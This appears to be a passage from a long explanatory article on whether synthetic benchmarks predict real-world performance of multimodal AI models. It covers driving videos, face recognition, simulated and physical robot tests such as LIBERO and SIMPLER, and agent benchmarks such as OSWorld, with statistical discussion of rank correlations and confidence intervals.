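Despite the reversals, the models ranked in broadly the same order on the synthetic driving videos and the real set. The rank correlation between their average accuracies on the two, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.87. Small models did poorly on both and large ones did well. But Gemma fell from fourth place to ninth, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B rose from thirteenth to seventh. A developer could have relied on the synthetic videos to choose between a tiny model and a large one, but not between two models of about the same size.

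The leader also changed, from Qwen3.5-27B on the synthetic driving videos to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the real ones, though its one-point lead there was too small to mean much. Rankings can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of videos. Kimi K3, an open model tested only on the real set, scored 85.4% overall to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's 83.2%, but Qwen led on the basic questions by 89.5% to 86.7%. For a driving assistant, basic skills such as noticing a red light may matter more than counting a queue.

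### Close on simulated scenes, further apart on filmed ones

A synthetic test can understate the difference between two models even if it ranks them in the same order as a real-world test. In *4DCodeBench*, Shen, Kovačič and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents short videos of events such as bread tearing or water flowing. The agents had to write programs that recreate each scene and its motion in three dimensions. Half of the 200 scenes were real videos, and half came from physics simulators.

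One measure works the same way for both halves. People wrote 1,251 yes-or-no questions about the scenes, covering what is present at the start and end, what happens in between, and how the materials behave where they touch. A Gemini model answers the questions using 16 frames of the reconstruction. If the agent has rebuilt the scene well, the answers will match those for the original.

GPT-6 Astra scored 90% on the simulated scenes and 85% on the real ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88% and 78%. The gap between them was two points on the simulated scenes and seven on the real ones. A two-point difference on 100 scenes would normally be considered a tie, so someone who saw only the simulated results might have concluded that the test could no longer distinguish these two models.

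The evidence for this widening is only suggestive. Each model had only one attempt at each scene, and the real scenes were not filmed versions of the simulated ones. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, Astra at "max" and Opus 5.5 at "high". Extra effort may help more with real footage than with simulated scenes, which would explain part of the widening.

Most of the 18 models did worse on the real scenes, with the largest drops among mid-ranked models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Shen and colleagues also found that agents used an average of 17% fewer tokens on real scenes. The agents may have stopped too early on the harder material, or found less in it that they could model.

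The benchmark's overall scores are less suitable for comparing the simulated and real halves. A simulator records the exact shape and position of every object, so the researchers could check the reconstructed geometry directly. For the real videos, they had to estimate depth and motion with other vision models, whose errors affect the score.

### Synthetic images that were harder, or no different

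Tests on synthetic images do not always overstate how well models perform. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Common-O Bench*, in which models saw two pictures of small groups of objects and had to pick from a list everything that appeared in both. An answer counted only if the whole set was right. GPT-4o could tell whether a given object was in a single picture 77% of the time, but it found the exact set of shared objects for only 35% of the pairs.

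About 45% of the benchmark's roughly 10,500 examples are photographs, and the rest come from a video game engine. The models generally did worse on the synthetic examples. The difference was smaller for weak models, as expected when a model gets almost nothing right on either kind. Ross and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The synthetic scenes have backgrounds such as green marble or aluminium and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. They may also look unlike the pictures in the models' training data.

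The photographs were also fairly simple visually. Four of the researchers placed up to seven objects on a plain surface such as a blanket or counter, kept them near the middle of the frame and avoided much overlap. The images are real, but in the terms used so far they are simplified rather than authentic. The result therefore disproves the idea that synthetic images are inherently easy, but it does not show that a model that can handle the synthetic scenes could also handle photographs of a real kitchen drawer.

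Some synthetic tests give almost the same scores as real ones, but this similarity can also mislead. For *The Unwritten Benchmark*, Yadav, Yilmaz and Yang (2026) filmed people writing with a dry pen, so that only the hand's movement and the nib's scratching revealed the word. Most of the test words are semi-synthetic, made by joining recordings of single letters. To check whether the joining mattered, they also recorded whole words written in one go, producing 309 files across silent video, sound alone, and the two combined.

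The score is the share of letters that the model gets right in the right position. These are the results for silent video.

| Model | Joined letters | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.85% | 8.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.71% | 9.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.38% | 10.86% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.03% | 7.79% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that joining the letters made the task neither easier nor harder, and the scores are close. They also describe the order of the models as identical, but GPT-4o is first on joined letters and third on whole words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash goes from third to first. With only about a hundred whole words per kind of recording, differences of one or two points and the change in order are probably noise.

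The agreement between the scores proves little either, because no model could do the task. Guessing letters at random would score about 4%, and favouring common letters would do better. Models will get similar scores on any two tests that are far too hard for them, even if the tests differ greatly. Testing people on both versions would have been more informative, because they got 81% of the letters right on silent video, but that study used only the joined version. Joined recordings have no strokes between letters, which should matter most in cursive writing. The missing strokes would affect someone who can read the pen's movements, but not a model that is guessing.

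### Twelve synthetic tests of face recognition

The best evidence that synthetic tests can rank models correctly comes from face recognition, where using real data raises legal problems. Face recognition models take in only images, so they are not multimodal, but the question is the same. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 12 sets of synthetic faces and 7 established sets of real ones. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. Each synthetic test had 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching pairs.

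The table gives results for five of the synthetic sets, averaged over the seven real sets. The results are based on the equal error rate, which is a model's error rate when it is set to make false matches and false rejections equally often. The first column shows how closely the synthetic and real error rates follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and the second shows how closely the two rankings of the models agree.

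| Synthetic set | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Vec2Face | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CemiFace | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.31 | −0.38 |

Whether SynMulti-PIE predicts real performance depends on the measure. Its scores have a linear correlation of 0.85 with real performance, but its ranking of models is unrelated to the real ranking. This can happen when a few very weak models do badly on every test. Their low scores keep the linear correlation high even if the better models are ordered at random. A synthetic test that only identifies the worst models is not much use for choosing among the best.

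Averaged over four error measures, the rank correlation was 0.87 for both MorphFace and Vec2Face, 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE and −0.52 for ControlFace10k. The two sets with the lowest correlations are the ones designed for evaluation.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that MorphFace and Vec2Face can reliably replace real faces for comparing models. Their agreement with the seven real test sets falls within the range of agreement among the real sets themselves. Closer agreement can't be expected, because the real sets don't rank models identically either. On one of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild, most recent systems score close to 100%, so their order is partly due to chance.

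However, these were the best two of twelve candidates, and the best of many tends to look a little better than it is, so testing them on new models would be worthwhile. Even with a correlation of 0.87, predictions about individual pairs can be seriously wrong. The correlation for the driving videos in GRAPE-Bench is about the same, and that benchmark has clear reversals.

Choosing the most realistic images would not have identified the best synthetic sets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured how far each synthetic set was from the real ones in image statistics. Sets that were very far away ranked models badly, but among the rest, closeness was a poor guide. CemiFace, for example, was closer to the real faces than Vec2Face but ranked the models less well. The makers of a synthetic test therefore have to check it against real results, and a good result for one set does not show that another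 made for the same purpose will work.

### Why good training data can make a bad test

CemiFace is also one of several synthetic datasets that can train face recognition models about as well as real photographs, but it was not a good test. Results from multimodal models also suggest that data can be useful for training without being a good test.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions about their artificially damaged videos and kept the real videos for testing. Its accuracy on the real set rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, about the level of Qwen models three times its size. It improved in all four conditions and at all three levels of difficulty, with the largest gain on the hardest questions, from 69.9% to 75.4%. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, since both sets use the same three-level scheme of multiple-choice questions. Training the model on the clear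 versions of the same videos would show how much the damage contributed.

Synthetic training data can beat real data. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025), Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues trained models to locate objects in images. They generated images in which objects appeared equally often in every position, and as few as 130 of these evened out the models' accuracy across positions. Training on synthetic images also improved performance on photographs from the COCO collection by 13%, and the resulting models did better than models trained on the full COCO training set.

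Balanced data can help in training, but it would make a test worse at predicting accuracy on ordinary photographs. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so such a test should have more objects there than in the corners. In training, rare cases are worth showing far more often than they occur, because the model needs enough examples to learn them.

A test must also include the kinds of input on which the models differ, while training data can help even if it omits many of them. Suppose 30% of real receipts are handwritten and a generator makes only printed ones. Model A reads 95% of printed receipts and 40% of handwritten ones, and model B reads 92% and 70%. A scores higher than B on the synthetic receipts, 95% to 92%, but lower on real ones, 78.5% to 85.4%. If A then trains on the generator's receipts and reaches 98% on printed ones, its score on real receipts rises to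 80.6%.

Training a model on a generator's output makes tests from the same generator even less trustworthy, as He and colleagues found when they varied the learning rate and training length for Qwen3.5-9B. At a high learning rate, increasing training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised the model's score on new synthetic videos from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered its score on real road videos from 77.8% to 75.0%. With two passes at a much lower rate, it scored about the same on synthetic videos (87.3%) but almost seven points higher on real ones (81.8%).

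## Robots in simulation and in physical settings

A robot's mistakes change the situation it has to deal with next, so robot benchmarks score whole attempts at a task. Many robots now run on a **vision-language-action model** (VLA), a multimodal model that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes a small VLA that uses one camera facing the scene and another on the robot's wrist. It plans 20 movements at a time, using seven numbers for each to specify how to shift and turn the hand and open or close the gripper. The robot carries out the first ten movements, and the model then uses new camera images to make a new plan.

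Roboticists call such a trained controller a policy. Its success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal within a time limit, with no credit for partial progress. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success if it reaches the goal at any moment, while *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) requires the goal to hold at the end. A bowl that lands on the plate and then rolls off would count as a success only under the *LIBERO-PRO* definition.

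### What a simulator simplifies

Most published success rates come from simulators. A simulator has to calculate what happens when the fingers close on an object, which depends on friction and the distribution of the object's weight, both hard to measure. SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot set-ups, contains mostly rigid objects. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), who made SIMPLER, gave these objects a uniform density where they could and friction values typical of the material.

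A simulation's appearance also affects results. The Octo-Base policy never succeeded at one SIMPLER task until the researchers adjusted the colours of the simulated arm, after which it succeeded 29.3% of the time. Simulated cameras also tend to produce sharp, evenly lit images unless someone adds noise and shadows. Variety is limited because every object needs its own three-dimensional model. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) includes 138 household objects for a low-cost arm, but all are rigid, so there are no cloths or cables. Starting positions usually come from a stored list.

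A simulated task can be harder than the physical one, even though the simulation leaves things out. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of physical attempts and in none of the simulated ones.

### How LIBERO became saturated

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs, was originally designed to study robots that learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations recorded by people steering the simulated arm. With a method that rehearses old examples, average success on newly introduced tasks over the course of training was at most 70% on the suite about different objects and 48% on the suite of long tasks.

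Later researchers dropped the sequence and trained policies on a whole suite, or all four of the usual suites, at once. OpenVLA, an early open model, reached 76.5%, and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 97.1%. By November 2026, *ThinkWAM* (2026) had reported 1,974 successes in 2,000 attempts. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all scored between 96.52% and 98.10%. Hickok cites a policy with only about half a million parameters that reached 95.1%, which suggests that a high score on LIBERO no longer requires much general ability.

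Zhou and colleagues explain that a policy can do well under the usual protocol by learning roughly where to reach for each task. The test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instruction, room, objects and goal. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

### LIBERO-PRO: moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing one part of a LIBERO task at a time. They tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, and reported that success fell from over 90% to 0% under some changes. Part of that drop came from a fault in the benchmark's released code. Chen and colleagues explain that the program took the instruction from the file's name, which never changed. When the new task was to move a plate instead of a bowl, the policy still received the instruction about the bowl, and the simulator recorded a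 failure because the plate had not been moved.

Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, with 500 attempts per suite for each change. The results are averages over the four suites.

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Object's colour, texture or size | 87% | 77% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 27% | 1% |
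| New target or goal | 26% | 20% |

On the public leaderboard, π0.5 averages 1% on new targets and goals. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each leaderboard entry had received, so the zeros in that column are unreliable. The position results are sounder, because swapping objects leaves the instruction unchanged. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on every suite when objects changed places. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) found in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that π0.5 scored 27% on swapped positions and 25% on new tasks, which almost exactly matches the corrected figures.

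The leaderboard also includes tests that move the task to a different room and table. OpenVLA averaged 68% on these, π0.5 53% and π0 39%. A single total doesn't show how a policy's results vary by type of change, and it depends on the mix of changes tested as well as on the policy. OpenVLA's total is 52%, although it solved none of the tests with swapped positions or new tasks.

Singh and Kanjilal measured how far an object has to move before π0.5 fails. On the object suite, it succeeded in all 200 attempts with the usual layout, in 91% when the target had moved 7 cm along one axis, in 60% at 14 cm and in 11% at 28 cm. At 35 cm it always failed, but in half of those attempts the object was beyond the arm's reach. RageVLA, which had trained on randomly rearranged scenes, succeeded in 45% of attempts at that distance and in 83% of those where the object was within reach.

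### LIBERO-Plus: moving the camera and the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including several versions of OpenVLA, under seven kinds of change. The second column below averages the drops in performance reported for each model.

| Change | Average fall, ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
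| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Instruction reworded | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background texture | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away. The averages also don't show the effect of hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera, which moves with the hand and so keeps much the same view of the object. A version without it scored only 16.8% when the main camera moved.

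#### Do the models ignore the instruction?

Zhou and colleagues gave a model the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", and it still picked up the salad dressing as usual. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object suite without an instruction as with one. They conclude that models largely ignore language. However, each scene in that suite belongs to only one task, so a model can infer the task from the layout without the instruction.

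Chen and colleagues watched 381 attempts by π0.5 in which they had altered the instruction or the scene. In 69% of them, the policy carried out a movement familiar from training, and in 27% it did what was asked or came close. Sometimes the familiar movement belonged to a different task, so the new wording had affected which movement the policy chose. In nine attempts, they had swapped the target with another object and placed that object 10 cm from the target's usual position. Every time, the arm followed the shift and picked up the wrong object. The policy was using its cameras to guide the arm, but not to identify the object the instruction referred to.

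#### Newer policies and a physical check

Several newer policies perform much better on LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO scored 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with altered starting poses, the change that had reduced π0's score to 6.6%. Swapped positions and new tasks remain harder. RageVLA averages 55% on these two LIBERO-PRO tests, against 11% for the best earlier model on the leaderboard, though part of that lead comes from the uncertainty over instructions. RageVLA had over 130,000 training runs in rearranged LIBERO scenes, so some of its gains may not carry over to other simulators or physical robots.

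All these changes were made in simulation, so they show that policies rely on fixed scenes but don't measure how much worse a policy does on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues tested the main weakness, reliance on position, on a physical UR5e arm. A policy trained in the ordinary way succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in unfamiliar positions. Another, trained on the same number of demonstrations but with layouts that required different movements for the same instruction, succeeded in 35 of 40. Reliance on position therefore also occurs outside simulation, and more varied training can greatly reduce it.

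### Comparing simulated and physical success

Researchers test whether a simulator predicts physical results by running the same policies in simulation and on physical robots, then comparing the success rates. They usually measure the linear relationship between the two sets of rates with the Pearson correlation, *r*.

Suppose that four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of physical attempts and in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated ones. The correlation *r* between the two sets of scores is 1, even though each simulated score is half the physical one. Swapping the simulated scores of the best two policies lowers *r* to 0.8.

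Li and colleagues point out that *r* can also be low when the ranking is right but the points lie on a curve, and that it is sensitive to noise when all the policies are about equally good. They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which is the average, over all policies, of the largest difference in physical success rate between a policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. In the example with the swap, the third and fourth policies are 20 points apart, so the largest differences are 0, 0, 20 and 20 points, and the MMRV is 10 points, or 0.10. If the physical success rates of those two policies had been 60% and 62%, the MMRV would have been only 0.01.

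#### SIMPLER and its limits

SIMPLER uses simulation to test policies trained on data from physical robots. Li and colleagues pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects, and tuned the simulated joints until the arm reproduced recorded movements. On three groups of tasks for Google's robot, the correlation *r* averaged 0.924 and MMRV averaged 0.056. The six policies ranged from one at the start of training to fully trained ones, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach.

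They also altered the scenes for two policies, in simulation and physically. New camera positions and table textures hurt performance in both settings, while lighting and extra objects mattered less. New patterned table tops lowered success by 25% physically and 24% in simulation. When Octo-Base appeared unusually sensitive to the arm's colour in simulation, they wrapped the physical arm in gift paper and found the same sensitivity. For these policies, at least, changing the simulated scenes revealed weaknesses that were also present in physical tests.

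However, Hickok cites a 2026 study in which SIMPLER's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with their ranking in 1,115 physical attempts.

#### The newest comparisons

Hickok ran five policies, trained without physical data from the test set-up, both in simulation and on a physical arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Simulation overestimated success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. The order of the top two is less certain, because they succeeded in 29 and 24 of their 45 physical attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

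Other simulators underestimate physical success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, although simulation and physical tests ranked the three policies in the same order on each task. The gaps are larger in *SimFoundry* (2026). On a dish-stacking task, π0 and π0.5 both succeeded in 100% of physical attempts, but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. A third policy succeeded in 40% of physical attempts and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.883, and the MMRV is 0, the best possible score, because a tie in physical success cannot count as a violation. The simulated scores alone would suggest that π0.5 is much better than π0 at this task.

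X2Real compares tasks rather than policies. Success in its simulator had a 0.96 correlation with physical success across general tasks, but the correlation fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. This suggests the simulator is less reliable when small errors in contact or control decide the outcome.

Agreement between simulated and physical results in one setting does not guarantee agreement in another, as with the rank reversals on images and video. After checking a simulator on similar policies and tasks, a developer can use it to discard weak policies, but the simulated success rate is rarely a safe estimate of the physical one.

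### How much 20 attempts can show

Physical success rates are uncertain too. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), for example, compares simulated and physical results over 20 starting arrangements per task. If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for a measured success rate of 70%, calculated with Wilson's method, which works better with few attempts than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

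| Attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 500 | 66% to 74% |
| 2,000 | 68% to 72% |

A perfect record in 20 attempts doesn't show that a policy is fully reliable, because a policy with a true success rate of 86% would achieve one in about 1 of every 20 such tests. Comparing two policies is harder. If one succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts and another in 10, the difference of 20 percentage points is only 1.3 standard errors. A difference between 70% and 60% would need about 170 attempts per policy to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Large effects need far fewer attempts, and the improvement from 3 to 35 successes out of 40 on the UR5e is clearly not due to chance.

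The best argument for simulation is that simulated tests are easier to repeat than physical ones. Singh and Kanjilal ran 12,000 attempts with each version of RageVLA, and anyone with the same files can start from the same positions. On a single consumer graphics card, SIMPLER runs about seven times faster than a physical test. In physical tests, someone has to reset the scene each time, and the equipment changes. Hickok cites a robot test site that reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the evaluation. A low correlation between simulated and physical results may therefore come partly from noise in the physical scores.

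However, running more simulated attempts reduces only chance variation. If a simulator models friction incorrectly, 12,000 attempts will give a precise estimate of the success rate in simulation, but that estimate may still be wrong for a physical robot. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to guide development and keeping physical tests as the standard.

### RoboArena: many robots in many places

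Physical testing can also expand when several institutions share the work. For *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. A server assigned each evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator ran one after the other from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which was better.

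The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking. It assigns each policy an ability *θ* and sets the probability that evaluators prefer A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*A − *θ*B)). If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of each type of task, because when both policies fail a task, the comparison gives little information about which is better.

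RoboArena collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven robot policies. To check the resulting ranking, it also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in total, and ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check favors RoboArena because the reference comes from the same tasks and evaluators as its own ranking, while the conventional test used different ones. Still, the reference covers a range of scenes, which makes it a better guide to general ability than a few arrangements on one table.

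The freedom to choose tasks also makes it hard to tell why a policy failed. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena is poorly suited to changing only the camera angle or an object's position, which is easy to do in LIBERO-Plus.

RoboArena's results are now also used to check simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated picking with 752 physical picking tasks from RoboArena and found a linear correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer physical attempts.

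## From single questions to whole tasks

Robot benchmarks score whole attempts at a task, but most other multimodal benchmarks consist of separate questions, each about one image or video. People who upload an image to an assistant often want something longer, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a working program. A model can read the image correctly and still fail to produce what they want.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks test

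*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 benchmarks with the way people used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in August and September 2024. The sample excluded business and education accounts and contained 42,617 conversations in which someone uploaded an image. To protect privacy, GPT-4o mini wrote short summaries of each conversation and its image, then used only those summaries to label the conversation with one or two of ten capabilities, such as recognition, text extraction, reasoning and code generation.

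About 74% of the conversations needed more than one capability. The most common pair was knowledge and writing, for example when someone uploads a document and asks for a policy or a research summary based on it.

The researchers split the benchmarks into separate tasks, kept the 866 that used still images and were reasonably narrow, and had language models label those too. For each pair of capabilities, they calculated a supply-to-demand ratio, the pair's share of benchmark tasks divided by its share of conversations. Recognition and reasoning, for example, appear together in 218 of the 866 tasks (25.2%) and in 3,437 conversations (8.1%), so the ratio is 3.12. The third column below comes from the published counts.

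| Pair of capabilities | Share of conversations | Share of benchmark tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 25.2% | 3.12 |
| Recognition and writing | 5.4% | 10.3% | 1.91 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 9.8% | 1.26 |
| Text extraction and writing | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and writing | 8.4% | 1.8% | 0.22 |
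| Recognition and code | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.09 |

Benchmarks favour tasks in which the model turns an image into a label, a number or a short explanation. The writing they test is mostly captions and descriptions. Three tasks combine recognition and code. One of them is redrawing a chart from its image, whereas users asked for things like a working interface based on a sketch.

The demand data in the ratio is old. People may not have asked for things that the models of 2024 did badly, so requests for code or finished documents could be more common now. Ye, Counts and colleagues repeated the analysis on ChatGPT conversations, but those date from November 2024 and January 2025. The labels also depend on the accuracy of the summaries, although people checked samples of 200 and mostly agreed with the model's labels.

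On the supply side, all the benchmarks come from one survey's catalogue, which may have missed some specialised benchmarks for turning images into code. A conversation has at most two labels, so it counts towards at most one pair, while a benchmark task can have up to four labels and count towards six pairs. This pushes the ratios up, so even the lowest ones are, if anything, too high. The ratio also gives equal weight to a task that every developer runs and one that nobody uses.

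Two annotators judged that only 30% of 200 sampled requests needed an image, meaning they could not reasonably have been made in text alone. In the rest, images such as screenshots of code mainly saved the user some typing.

### How errors build up

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If errors in different steps are independent, the model has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of completing the task.

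| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Models do not always reach 99% even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. The questions come in families of four close variants. When the models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged only 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

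A model can do better by checking its work. Suppose it detects 80% of its wrong steps and repeats each of those once, with the usual 95% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 95 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and it completes 89% of ten-step tasks instead of 60%.

This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. If a model misreads a number because the scan is faint, it will probably misread it again. If only one in five retries succeeded, the model would complete 65% of the tasks.

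Shared causes of error can also make the original 60% too low. Suppose a model cannot read the document in 5% of tasks and fails every step of those, but makes no errors in the rest. It still gets 95% of steps right, but completes 95% of tasks. If instead no two errors fell in the same task, it would complete only 50%. A 95% success rate per step is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 50% to 95% on the whole task.

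### The same mistake three times

VIALS-AA, the test of scientific images, gives some evidence of how often errors repeat. Artificial Analysis gives credit for a task only if all three attempts succeed, because scientists cannot rely on a result that changes between runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks on all three attempts and failed about a quarter of them on all three. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, a score of 63% would imply that it was right on 86% of individual attempts, and it would have failed almost none of the tasks three times.

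Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 45% on every attempt. It therefore has more to gain from retrying, provided there is a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Extra checking does not help if each check repeats the original mistake. One task is to find the molecular weight of protein spot 22 in an image of a gel, where a spot's height indicates its weight. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times, with added grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok measured the printed label and its arrow instead of the faint spot, which is slightly lower than the label.

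Different models can also make the same mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests inferences that people make from a scene almost without thinking, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. In *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), Elorian, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, shows a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps have room for them, but Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra had three attempts each and answered no every time, so neither retrying nor comparing models would have exposed the error.

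In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two are effectively tied. Scale AI puts human performance at 93.1%.

Strict grading may explain some of that gap. Another question is about which side of a painting a traveller entered the scene from. The correct answer is the bottom edge, and all three models answered "the lower-left side", which is arguably close. But a few strictly graded answers can't explain a gap of almost 40 points.

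### Producing finished work from authentic files

Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark tests the kind of work that the Copilot study found missing from most benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 private tasks in ten industries. The model receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and must produce a slide deck, spreadsheet, report or marked-up image. It works as an agent, choosing its own actions, and can run code, search the web and view images for up to 250 turns.

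Tasks have an average of about 70 weighted criteria, based on expert judgement. Some are baseline checks that models should pass, and the others are harder "Climb" criteria meant to separate strong models. The main score counts only the Climb criteria. For example, if a task had three of them, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an agent that met the first and last would score 70%, regardless of its results on the baseline checks. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, judges the finished files.

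In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. These scores measure the share of harder criteria met, not the share of tasks completed. An agent could score 57% by doing 57% of the tasks perfectly and failing the rest, and an employer could use the finished work. An agent could also score 57% by meeting 57% of the harder criteria on every task without finishing any, and an employer would then have to correct all of its work.

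The top model varies by industry. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in healthcare, Gemini 4 Argon in science, and Claude Opus 5.5 in education and construction. With an average of 20 tasks per industry, small leads could easily be due to chance. Differences in cost are much clearer. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $32 per task, Gemini 4 Carbon about $6, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within ten points of the leader, $1.11.

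Because the tasks are private, developers cannot train on them, but outsiders also cannot check whether the criteria are reasonable.

### Using a computer through screenshots

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, responds with an action such as clicking or typing, and then receives a new screenshot. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), the first benchmarks for such agents used synthetic interfaces. OSWorld (2024) used real operating systems and programs instead. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts 369 tasks in OSWorld, and a program checks the computer's final state to decide whether the agent completed each one.

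OSWorld is close to saturation. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results checked by the benchmark's team, ranked Intelligence-Indeed Agent first in August, with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without extra help such as a text description of the screen. The gap is less than two standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. Several developers now report scores above the human level.

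The tasks are short, however, and take people a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored over 300 tasks by the subgoals that agents reached, and Claude Opus 5 got 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The different scoring could account for some of this modest drop. Longer tasks have lowered scores much more.

#### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim travel expenses by following a written guide, finding the right amounts in noisy receipts, matching them to emails and bank records, and recovering the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should do. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

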